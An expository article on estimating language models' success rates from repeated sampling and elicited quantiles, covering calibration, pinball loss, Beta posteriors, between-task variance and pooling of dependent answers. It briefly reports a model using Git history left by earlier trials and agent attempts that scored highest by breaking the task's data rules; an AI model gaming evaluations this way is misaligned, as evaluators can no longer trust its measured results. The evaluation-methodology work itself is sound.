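# Quantile estimates of model success rates from repeated sampling, and their calibration

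## What is being estimated and how it is asked

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can complete a task on one try and fail it on the next. Its *success rate* is the probability that it completes a given task, or a task drawn from a given set, in a given setup. Researchers can estimate this rate by running the model many times and counting the successes, or by repeatedly asking a language model (the same one or a different one) what the rate probably is. Either method yields a distribution over possible rates. The two distributions may differ, and the one that comes from asking is usually easier to obtain but harder to verify.

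Suppose an evaluator has 100 programming tasks and wants to know how often model B completes them. She asks model A for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of B's success rate on the set instead of running B. The answer is 35%, 50% and 65%. She repeats the question nineteen more times, and the numbers vary slightly between answers. It is easy to infer the wrong distribution from the resulting sixty numbers.

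### Attempts, runs and repeats

An *attempt* is one try by a model at a task, scored as success or failure. The success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if they continued without end. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this expected accuracy and define it as the limit of the average of C over N sampled responses as N grows, where C is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. They found success rates anywhere between 0 and 1 among questions where one sampled response was wrong, and also among those where it was right, so a single attempt is poor evidence of the success rate. Scoring a stated rate s against single attempts instead of the true rate μ therefore adds noise. They show that the average of (s − C)² equals (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ), where the second term is the added noise. For example, a forecaster who correctly states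 a success rate of 50% still has a squared error of 0.25 against any single attempt.

A success rate is specific to a model and a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran several models 32 times on each of a set of command-line tasks, using a fresh environment for every attempt. On a task called token-auth-websocket, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none of its 32 attempts and the much larger GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. Both had predicted an 88% chance of success. The rate is also specific to the tools, the time limit and the software around the model, so changing any of them changes the quantity being estimated.

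A model's success rate on a set of tasks is the average of its success rates on the individual tasks, if each task is equally likely to come up. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates this rate by pooling ten passes over 500 tasks. The paper calls each pass a "run", a word that has a different meaning in elicitation.

*Elicitation* here means asking a person or a model to state an estimate, though AI evaluators also use the word to mean drawing out a model's full capability. A *run* starts the whole procedure again with a new context and any other changes the evaluator wants to make, such as to the wording, the persona in the prompt or the base model. A *repeat* is another sample within a run, in which only the sampling randomness changes. The evaluator's twenty answers could be twenty runs, one run sampled twenty times, or four runs of five repeats, and "we asked twenty times"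 doesn't specify which. Separate runs can still have correlated errors. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found that errors were as strongly correlated across paraphrases of a question as across repeated samples of a single prompt.

Several estimates written in one response are not repeated samples. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, requested five weighted probability estimates per response and treats them as interdependent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in view. For one question, the five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The middle one matched the 2% that a separate call had produced as a single answer.

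### Why ask for quantiles

A *quantile triple* is three stated quantiles of an unknown quantity, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In A's answer, the 25th percentile is 35% and the 75th is 65%, which means a 25% chance that B's rate is below 35% and a 25% chance that it is above 65%. These percentiles divide the probability into four equal parts but don't specify how far the lowest and highest parts extend.

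Asking for a "best guess" would be simpler but ambiguous. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that some honest forecasters will report a mean, and others a median or some other quantile. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that B's rate is about 5%, because the tasks need a tool that B lacks, and a 30% chance that it is about 60%. The mean is 21.5% and the median is 5%, and the forecaster could reasonably report either. Gneiting also shows that if the quantity isn't specified in advance, a forecaster who knows more can score worse. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knew the process exactly and reported its true mean had a slightly higher mean absolute error (0.97) than one who always stated a value close to zero (0.96).

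A point guess also doesn't indicate how uncertain it is. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for eliciting whole distributions from language models.

Many prompts ask for the lowest and highest plausible values. This *plausibility range* has no stated probability of containing the true value.

### Three distributions

B's success rate on the 100 tasks is a fixed number that the evaluator does not know. A distribution over that number describes the evaluator's uncertainty. It narrows with evidence and would shrink to a point with unlimited attempts. Counting successes over repeated attempts gives such a distribution, commonly a Beta posterior. The triple 35, 50, 65 also describes uncertainty about this fixed rate.

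Success rates differ between tasks, and this spread does not shrink with more attempts. For example, B could have an average success rate of 50% on each of two sets of ten tasks. In the split set, it completes five tasks 95% of the time and the other five 5% of the time. In the uniform set, it completes every task half the time. The chance that B passes eight attempts in a row at a randomly chosen task is about 33% on the split set and 0.4% on the uniform set.

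Real agents differ in the same way. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gives each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the model listed as Opus passed 6 tasks every time, 11 some of the time and 8 never; for Grok, the counts were 1, 19 and 5. These counts somewhat overstate how many tasks a model always or never passes, since a task with a true success rate of 10% will show no passes in eight attempts 43% of the time. The share of tasks passed on all eight attempts can be read as the chance that eight new attempts would all succeed only if attempts are independent and identically distributed given the task and a fixed configuration, as the benchmark's description notes.

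The prompt "Give the quartiles of B's success rate on these tasks" is ambiguous, because the quartiles could describe either the spread across tasks or the uncertainty about the overall rate. For the split set, 5%, 50% and 95% would correctly describe the tasks, but as quartiles for B's overall rate they would express almost complete uncertainty. It is safer to define the quantity in the prompt as the share of all attempts across the whole set that would succeed.

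Then there is the spread of the guesses. Suppose the medians in A's twenty answers, in order of size, are

46, 47, 47, 48, 48, 49, 49, 49, 50, 50, 50, 50, 51, 51, 51, 52, 52, 53, 53, 54.

The quartiles of the guesses are 48.5 and 51.5, so the middle half spans 3 points. The range given in a typical answer is 35 to 65, which spans 30 points. If B's true rate is 62%, it falls within the range given in the answer but more than 10 points above the upper quartile of the guesses.

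These two widths need not agree. At a sampling temperature of zero (the setting that removes nearly all randomness from the output), the twenty guesses would be almost identical and their quartiles would nearly coincide, without any new information about B. Asking two hundred times would locate the quartiles of the guesses more precisely but would not bring them closer to 35 and 65. If all the guesses are off in the same direction, their spread does not reflect this *shared error*. Combining the twenty full triples would give a different distribution, which depends on the pooling rule.

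The spread of a model's guesses can be studied in its own right. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a probe, a small predictor that reads a model's internal activations, to forecast the quantiles of the numbers the model would produce. The probe's 50%, 90% and 95% ranges contain close to those percentages of the model's own sampled answers. This check doesn't use the true value, so a model that always answered wrongly could pass it.

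In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts, each a language model with its own persona, estimate quantities that included AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. They conclude that the spread within a panel only partly tracks uncertainty, because it indicates where disagreement is largest but not how large it is.

### Calibration of a range

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. Ranges are calibrated when their coverage equals their declared level, so calibrated 25th-to-75th percentile ranges contain the true value in half of all cases. If a forecaster's 25th-to-75th percentile ranges contained the true value nine times in ten, they would be too wide.

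People, by contrast, tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In Alpert and Raiffa's 1969 study of human assessors, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), about one third of true values fell inside the quartile ranges, which should contain half.

Coverage has to be measured over many questions, because any one success rate is either inside its range or not. The evaluator fixes the endpoints of the stated ranges, draws many questions and counts how many true rates fall inside. An ordinary confidence interval differs because the unknown value stays fixed and the endpoints vary with the data. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval like a prediction interval swaps what is fixed with what is random. The evaluator's count is also noisy. Over 40 unrelated questions, perfectly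 calibrated quartile ranges would contain 20 true rates on average, and anything from 14 to 26 would be unremarkable.

A forecaster's 25th-to-75th percentile range can contain half of the true rates even if all the others lie above it. A stricter test checks every stated quantile. A quarter of the true rates should lie below the 25th percentile, half below the median and a quarter above the 75th. Renda and colleagues define calibration this way.

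A plausibility range has no declared level, so its coverage cannot show whether it is calibrated. In the benchmark tests of Lorenz and Fritz, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true success rate in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Coverage of 80% would be perfect for ranges declared at 80%, but it would mean that 50% ranges were far too wide and 95% ranges clearly too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz warn that readers should not treat these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. By contrast, *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, requested 90% ranges, so the best model's coverage of 79.1% counts as overconfidence of 11 points. An analyst can say afterwards that a set of plausibility ranges behaved like 60% ranges, but this describes past cases, not a level the forecaster claimed.

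### Scoring a triple

Coverage ignores distance: a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by forty. *Pinball loss*, the standard score for a stated quantile, takes distance into account and penalises misses above and below in unequal proportion. For level τ (0.25 for the 25th percentile), stated value q and true value y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the truth is at or above the stated value,

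(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the truth is below it.

Here is A's triple with a true rate of 62%, in percentage points.

| Quantile | Stated value | Truth lies | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 35 | 27 above | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| 50th | 50 | 12 above | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 75th | 65 | 3 below | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The losses sum to 13.5 and average 4.5. If the quartiles of the twenty guesses (48.5, 50 and 51.5) were used as quartiles for the rate, the losses would be 3.375, 6 and 7.875, an average of 5.75. Had the true rate been 50.5%, this narrower triple would have had the lower average loss, 0.33 against 2.58 for the wider one. A single question is not enough to tell which triple is better, so evaluators average the loss over many questions.

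The unequal weights tie the score to a quantile. Raising q by a small step increases the loss by (1 − τ) times the step if the truth lies below q, and reduces it by τ times the step if the truth lies above. In expectation, these changes balance exactly when the probability that the truth lies below q is τ, so forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating the τ-quantile of their own distribution. Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, only this piecewise linear loss and rescaled versions of it have this property.

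*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same score for COVID-19 forecasts, but with an extra factor of 2, so A's triple would score 9 instead of 4.5. The paper also shows that the score splits into parts that are easy to interpret. Of the 9 points, 5 come from the width of the range and 4 from the distance between the median and the truth. If the truth lay outside the range, there would be a further penalty.

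### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose eight models have success rates of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% on some set of tasks. A forecaster who knows this overall pattern, but not which model has which rate, states 25, 45 and 65 for every model. Four of the eight rates fall inside the range, two below and two above, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between the models. A second forecaster gives each model its own range, 10 points wide. Four of the eight rates again fall inside their ranges, and the other four miss by 3 points. Coverage is the same for both forecasters, but the average pinball loss is 8.3 for the first and about 2.2 for the second, if the second forecaster's median is off by 2 points when the rate falls inside the range and by 8 when it falls outside.

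Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call the first type climatological, after a weather forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, this forecaster's standard calibration plot was essentially as flat as that of an ideal forecaster who knew the current state of the atmosphere. They recommend seeking the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts that are still calibrated.

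A forecast of a single probability can also be calibrated without being informative. Someone who states 45% for every attempt by the eight models will see about 45% of the attempts succeed. The Brier score (the mean squared error of stated probabilities) equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is that of the outcomes. A constant forecast at the average rate has zero reliability and zero resolution. For the simulated panels of Lorenz and Fritz, reliability was 0.006, resolution 0.040 and uncertainty 0.163, so the panels gained far more from distinguishing between agents than they lost to miscalibration. One benchmark, CyberGym, supplied 95% of the task evaluations behind those figures.

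### Who needs such estimates

Evaluators often have few attempts to go on, and a long agent task can be expensive to run even ten times. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 35% to 93%. A stated distribution might make up for some of the missing data. Renda and colleagues found that the distributions they elicited were about as informative as five data points, though their questions were about averages in public data on jobs, companies and health, not success rates.

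An agent needs an estimate of its chance of success before it starts, to decide how many turns to take, how long to reason, or whether to pass the task to a stronger model. Suvarna and colleagues elicit this *prospective confidence* from the task description alone. On one of their tasks, mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and solved 1 of 32 attempts. A rule that passed low-confidence tasks to GLM-5.2 would have worked well there, because GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 32. On token-auth-websocket, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 88% but never solved the task, and the same rule would have left the task with it.

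Builders of risk models need probabilities that nobody can measure directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes asking human experts, and language models playing experts, to estimate them. For example, they might be asked how likely a crime group is to develop a piece of malware if a given benchmark task is the hardest its AI system can solve, where "can solve" means succeeding in more than nine out of ten attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses estimates like these in models of whole attacks. These models combine many estimates, so ranges that are too narrow at each step will tend to make the range for the total risk too narrow as well.

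## Estimating a success rate from repeated attempts

To check an answer such as A's 35, 50 and 65, the evaluator must compare it with a measured success rate. That measurement is also uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of attempts at a limited number of tasks, and the usual ways of calculating its uncertainty can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### One task

Suppose B makes K attempts at a single task and succeeds on each with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. Any particular sequence with S successes then has probability p^S × (1 − p)^(K − S). Many sequences contain S successes, and counting them gives the binomial distribution:

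P(S successes) = C(K, S) × p^S × (1 − p)^(K − S),

where C(K, S) is the number of ways to choose which S of the K attempts succeed. The observed share S/K has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the same model for safety failures, sending a language model one prompt many times and estimating the chance that any single response is unsafe.

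The binomial distribution gives the probability of a count when p is known, but the evaluator knows the count and wants a distribution over p. She needs a prior, a distribution that describes what she believed about p before the attempts. The convenient choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying it by the binomial probability adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b, so the posterior is Beta(a + S, b + K − S). With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform between 0 and 1.

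The table shows the quartiles for 7 successes in 10 attempts and for 70 in 100. The second prior, Beta(2, 8), has a mean of 20% and might suit an evaluator who has seen similar models mostly fail.

| Prior | Successes | Posterior | 25th | 50th | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 58% | 68% | 76% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 70 of 100 | Beta(71, 31) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 7 of 10 | Beta(9, 11) | 37% | 45% | 52% |
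| Beta(2, 8) | 70 of 100 | Beta(72, 38) | 62% | 66% | 69% |

Under the uniform prior, increasing the attempts from ten to a hundred narrows the interquartile range from 18 points to 6, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. The sceptical prior lowers the median by 23 points after ten attempts, but only by 4 after a hundred. Quartiles from ten attempts therefore mean little unless the evaluator also states her prior.

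Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use the uniform prior throughout *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* so that the results alone determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter ranges, but point out that the information needed to choose a good one is usually missing or unreliable.

### Small samples

Many evaluators skip the Beta distribution and report the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws are approximately normal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended such intervals when most published evaluations had no error bars, but the recommendation assumed a large number of questions. With ten attempts, the normal approximation gives strange results, as these 95% intervals show.

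| Method | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 42 to 98% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 40 to 89% | 72 to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 35 to 93% | 69 to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 39 to 89% | 72 to 100% |

After ten successes in ten attempts, the normal interval has zero width, as if the evaluator were certain that B never fails. After nine successes in ten, its upper limit is 109%.

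Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true rate by drawing true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulating datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. With ten results, all eleven possible success counts are equally likely, and two of them (0 and 10) produce an interval of zero width. The normal method's 95% intervals therefore can't contain the true rate more than 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. Even with 100 results, they contained it in only 92.5% of simulations.

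Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior contained it about as often as their declared level at every sample size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Since the better methods take one line of code, there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a single task.

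### Many tasks

Now suppose the evaluator draws T tasks at random from a much larger set, and B makes K attempts at each. Let p_t be B's success rate on task t. Across the larger set, these rates have mean μ and variance V_b, the between-task variance. The outcome of a single attempt at task t has variance p_t(1 − p_t), and its average over tasks is the within-task variance, V_w.

B's observed share on a randomly drawn task varies because the task may be easy or hard, which contributes V_b, and because B may be lucky or unlucky on its K attempts, which contributes V_w/K. Averaging over T independently drawn tasks divides both by T:

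Variance of the mean = V_b/T + V_w/(TK).

The two variances add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of one attempt at a random task.

For example, an evaluator might run B ten times on each of 40 tasks and find a mean success rate of 0.5, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. The variance of the mean is then 0.15/40 + 0.10/400 = 0.004, so the standard error is about 6.3 points. If she treats all 400 attempts as independent, she gets a variance of 0.25/400 and a standard error of 2.5 points. Her quartiles for B's success rate would then be about 48% and 52%, when they should be about 46% and 54%.

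More attempts at the same 40 tasks barely reduce the standard error. Even unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.1 points, whereas one attempt at each of 400 different tasks would lower it to 2.5.

To get the right standard error, Miller recommends simply averaging the attempts at each task and then working only with the task averages. Here the 40 averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.40, and dividing that by the square root of 40 gives the same standard error of 6.3 points.

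Small designs are common. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists 66 terminal tasks with three attempts each as one component of its index. With the variances assumed above, that component's standard error would be 5.3 points.

Tasks can also resemble each other, in which case 40 tasks give less information than 40 independent ones would. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with grade-school maths problems generated from templates. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success, so another problem from the same template added little information.

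### Fixed benchmark or wider set

The between-task term matters only if the tasks represent a wider set. If the evaluator cares only about those 40 tasks, their difficulty is part of what she wants to measure. The only remaining error comes from chance variation between attempts, and the standard error in the example falls to 1.6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with published questions as an example of this case, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so both terms count. The prompt to A should specify which success rate to estimate, because "B's success rate on these 100 tasks" and "B's success rate on tasks like these" have different true answers and call for different ranges.

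Pooling all attempts gives the wrong standard error both for new problems and for the problems tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error with 16 models, 99 recent programming problems and five attempts per problem for each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

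Repetition helps more when there are more tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In an example of Miller's, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. A second attempt at every task then cuts the variance of the mean by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller potential benefit. Their models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of problems, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

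Agent tasks may lie between these cases. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved an average of 23.9% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across ten passes. If attempts were independent, that standard deviation implies a within-task variance of about 0.10 (0.014² × 500), a little over half of the total variance at that success rate.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the best number of attempts per task for a fixed budget, which is the square root of (V_w × cost of a new task) / (V_b × cost of an attempt). In the example above, ten attempts per task would be best only if a new task cost as much as 150 attempts. But some repetition is necessary, because with one attempt per task, an evaluator can't separate the two variances and so can't calculate the error for a fixed benchmark.

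When two models are compared on the same tasks, much of the between-task variance cancels in the difference, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Wang found that, for pairs of models, the noise from attempts usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts therefore help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's success rate.

### What breaks independence

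The within-task term assumes that attempts at a task are independent once the task and setup are fixed. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that error bars will be too narrow if shared server conditions make responses correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 between attempts at the same task, beyond what the task's success rate explains, would raise the fixed-benchmark standard error in the example from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

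The simplest failure is that the attempts are duplicates. A provider may cache a response and return it again when it receives the same prompt, or the evaluator may use the same random seed (the number that starts the sampling) for all ten attempts. Ten copies of one answer give no more information than a single attempt, but in the data they look like a task that B always passes or always fails. The estimated within-task variance therefore falls when the real uncertainty rises. Zhou and colleagues list caching and changes in the provider's service as threats to their analysis, but they did not monitor either.

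Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found standard deviations above 1.5 points between passes at that setting, because parallel computation and rounding on the servers introduce small differences that grow over a long task. Temperature can also change the success rate, so a rate measured at zero may not hold for a model deployed at 1.0. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

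Earlier attempts may also leave behind information that later attempts can use. According to a guide by the software company Red Hat, Anthropic caught its model Claude using the Git history (the record of earlier code changes) from previous trials. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, prevented this by giving every attempt its own container, with network access only to the model. They had six pairings of agent and model improve the same flight-delay predictor 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical attempts was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. With three attempts per pairing, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead in 28 to 44% of comparisons. This design couldn't control every condition, because the hosting company can change the software, load or routing behind a model at any time.

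Their experiment also shows that a success rate depends on what counts as success. Ten of the 312 attempts, including the seven that scored highest, broke the task's data rules.

Faults that affect every attempt are the hardest to detect, because no formula based on the spread between attempts includes them. If a broken scaffold makes B fail, all ten attempts agree and the error bar is narrow, but it is an error bar around the broken setup's success rate. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking hardly changed. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

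### The inference budget

Agents usually work under a limit on tokens (the units of text they read and write), turns, time or money, and a higher limit can turn failures into successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave several models much larger token budgets than usual on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

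In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings of the budget, or about 5 percentage points per doubling. If model A assumes a large budget when it forecasts model B's success rate, but the evaluator gives B a small one, the rate can fall outside A's range even though A judged B well. The prompt should therefore state the budget, including when a model forecasts its own success.

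The logarithmic pattern may not extend to other work. AISI notes that results from METR, another evaluation organisation, suggest it does not hold for all software engineering tasks. AISI also notes that its own samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost around $4,000 per model.

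### Quantiles across tasks and queries

As with the split and uniform sets, the average success rate doesn't determine the results of repeated attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt with its other scaffold. If its success rate had been the same on every task, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five independent attempts and 0.5% all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because it solved many tasks almost always or almost never. Predicting how much retries help therefore requires the distribution of success rates across tasks, which its quantiles describe.

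One attempt per task is not enough to estimate that distribution. Yang and colleagues tried to predict, for each maths question, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. When they used a single scored answer (0 or 1) as the success rate, the mean squared error for the model Qwen3-8B grew from 0.05 at k = 1 to 0.15 at k = 64. When they estimated the success rate from many samples, the error stayed close to zero. Even with a moderate number of attempts, luck makes the observed shares more spread out than the true rates. In the 40-task example, the variance is 0.16 for the observed shares and 0.15 for the true rates.

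The extreme quantiles matter most for rare and harmful behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies the probability that a given query produces an unwanted response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for only one query in n. Then Q(100), the 99th percentile, is roughly the highest probability among a hundred queries, and Q(10,000), the 99.99th percentile, is roughly the highest among ten thousand.

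A small test set contains no one-in-a-hundred-thousand query, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the set. They transform each probability p to −log(−log p) and fit a straight line against log n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. Their logarithms are −9.21 and −6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying the second logarithm by 0.75 twice gives a forecast of about 2% for the worst query among 100,000. A behaviour that would almost never appear in a test of a thousand queries could therefore realistically appear in deployment.

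Tests of the method used 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 chemical and biological substances to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The largest of n random draws exceeds the true Q(n) about 63% of the time, so a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would be too low more often than this method was. The fitted lines therefore probably run somewhat high, which is safer than running low. The method assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries.

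### Yardstick noise

Measurement error can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose B's true success rate on a wide set of tasks is 50%, and A's 25th-to-75th percentile range is 45% to 55%. The evaluator measures B on 40 random tasks with ten attempts each, which gives the same standard error as before, 6.3 points. Her result will fall outside A's range 43% of the time, even though the range is centred on the true rate.

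The problem grows as forecasts improve. The table assumes a perfectly calibrated forecaster, normal distributions for both the forecaster's uncertainty and the measurement error, and the same 40-task measurement.

| Stated 50% range | Contains the true rate | Contains the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 65 | 50% | 48% |
| 45 to 55 | 50% | 39% |
| 48 to 52 | 50% | 23% |

The best-informed of these forecasters would look badly overconfident, while the vaguest would look almost perfect.

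Real benchmarks produce noise of this size. Qiu took the published results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random. The typical agent's score varied with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When the 40 tasks came from only two code repositories, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, about the same as for 26 tasks drawn at random from the full set.

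The evaluator can ask A to forecast the measured score instead of the underlying rate. A calibrated forecaster would then widen the range of 45 to 55 to about 43 to 57. Alternatively, she can ask A for the success rate on the 40 tasks themselves, which reduces the measurement error to only 1.6 points. A range of 45 to 55 that is calibrated for that rate would contain the measured rate 49% of the time. Testing twenty models on the same 40 tasks would not provide twenty independent checks of A's ranges, because if those tasks happen to be easy, most of the measured rates will be too high together.

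## How dependence and pooling shape the combined estimate

The medians in A's twenty answers average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the evaluator treated them as twenty independent measurements of B's success rate, she would get a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% range of 49 to 51%. If B's true rate is 62%, her average is about 25 standard errors too low. Her calculation assumes that the errors in separate answers are unrelated and mostly cancel. The source of the errors determines how much they cancel and how she should combine the full ranges.

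### The parts of an error

Suppose she starts R runs and takes K repeats in each. The median stated in repeat k of run j is

x(j, k) = θ + b + u(j) + e(j, k),

where θ is B's true success rate. The shared error b is the same in every answer to this question. For example, A's training data may include an announcement that exaggerated B's abilities. The run error u(j) affects all repeats in run j but differs between runs, as when the persona of a sceptical engineer lowers every estimate in its run. The repeat error e(j, k) comes from sampling randomness alone.

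In the average of all RK answers, θ and b remain as they are, the R run errors are averaged, and so are the RK repeat errors. Assume that the three kinds of error are uncorrelated and average zero over many questions, with variances V_shared, V_run and V_repeat. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by their number, so

expected squared error = V_shared + V_run/R + V_repeat/(RK).

More repeats per run reduce only the last term, and more runs reduce the last two, but neither reduces the first. (If A is too optimistic about models in general, b does not average zero, and the mean of b² replaces V_shared.) The variance of a measured success rate has a similar form, with tasks in place of runs, but a large enough sample removes all of that variance.

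The table shows the result for variances of 60, 30 and 10 squared percentage points.

| Design | Expected squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 run of 20 repeats | 60 + 30 + 0.5 = 90.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 runs of 5 repeats | 60 + 7.5 + 0.5 = 68 | 8.2 |
| 20 runs of 1 repeat | 60 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 62 | 7.9 |
| Unlimited runs | 60 | 7.7 |

For a fixed number of calls, separate runs are always at least as good as repeats. Repeats make sense when starting a run takes a lot of time or compute, for example because the model must first read a long document, or when the evaluator wants to know how much of the variation is sampling noise.

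Whether an error is shared depends on what the evaluator varies between runs. If every run uses A, then A's misconceptions about B are part of b. If the runs use different base models, misconceptions specific to A become run error and partly average out, while those common to all the models stay in b. Variation can also add error without removing any, because an odd persona or a weak base model increases V_run and may leave V_shared unchanged.

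The evaluator can estimate V_repeat from the spread within runs and V_run from the spread between run averages. Neither spread reflects b. As Zou and Liu point out in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a bias common to several vendors' models is always added to the truth in their answers, so no way of combining the answers can separate the two. To estimate V_shared, the evaluator needs questions whose true answers she knows.

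### Independence given the truth

Two answers are conditionally independent given the truth if someone who already knows θ could learn nothing about one answer from the other:

p(x₁, x₂ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ).

The condition "given θ" matters because accurate forecasters' answers should be correlated across questions. They will all state high rates for strong models and low rates for weak ones. Only correlation between their errors is a problem, so an analyst has to subtract the true values from the answers before calculating the correlation.

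Answers from separate API calls are independent only given the model and the prompt. Each call starts with an empty context and its own random numbers, so no answer can influence another, but the model is a common cause of all the answers. An evaluator who knew that B's rate was 62% and saw a first answer of 50% would correctly expect the second answer to be near 50% too. In the notation above, the errors of answers from separate runs have a covariance of V_shared, and those of repeats within a run have a covariance of V_shared + V_run, even when each answer comes from a new call.

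*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses a decision maker whose human experts give dependent opinions because they share information. Repeated samples from one model are an extreme case, since they share the same training data, parameters and prompt.

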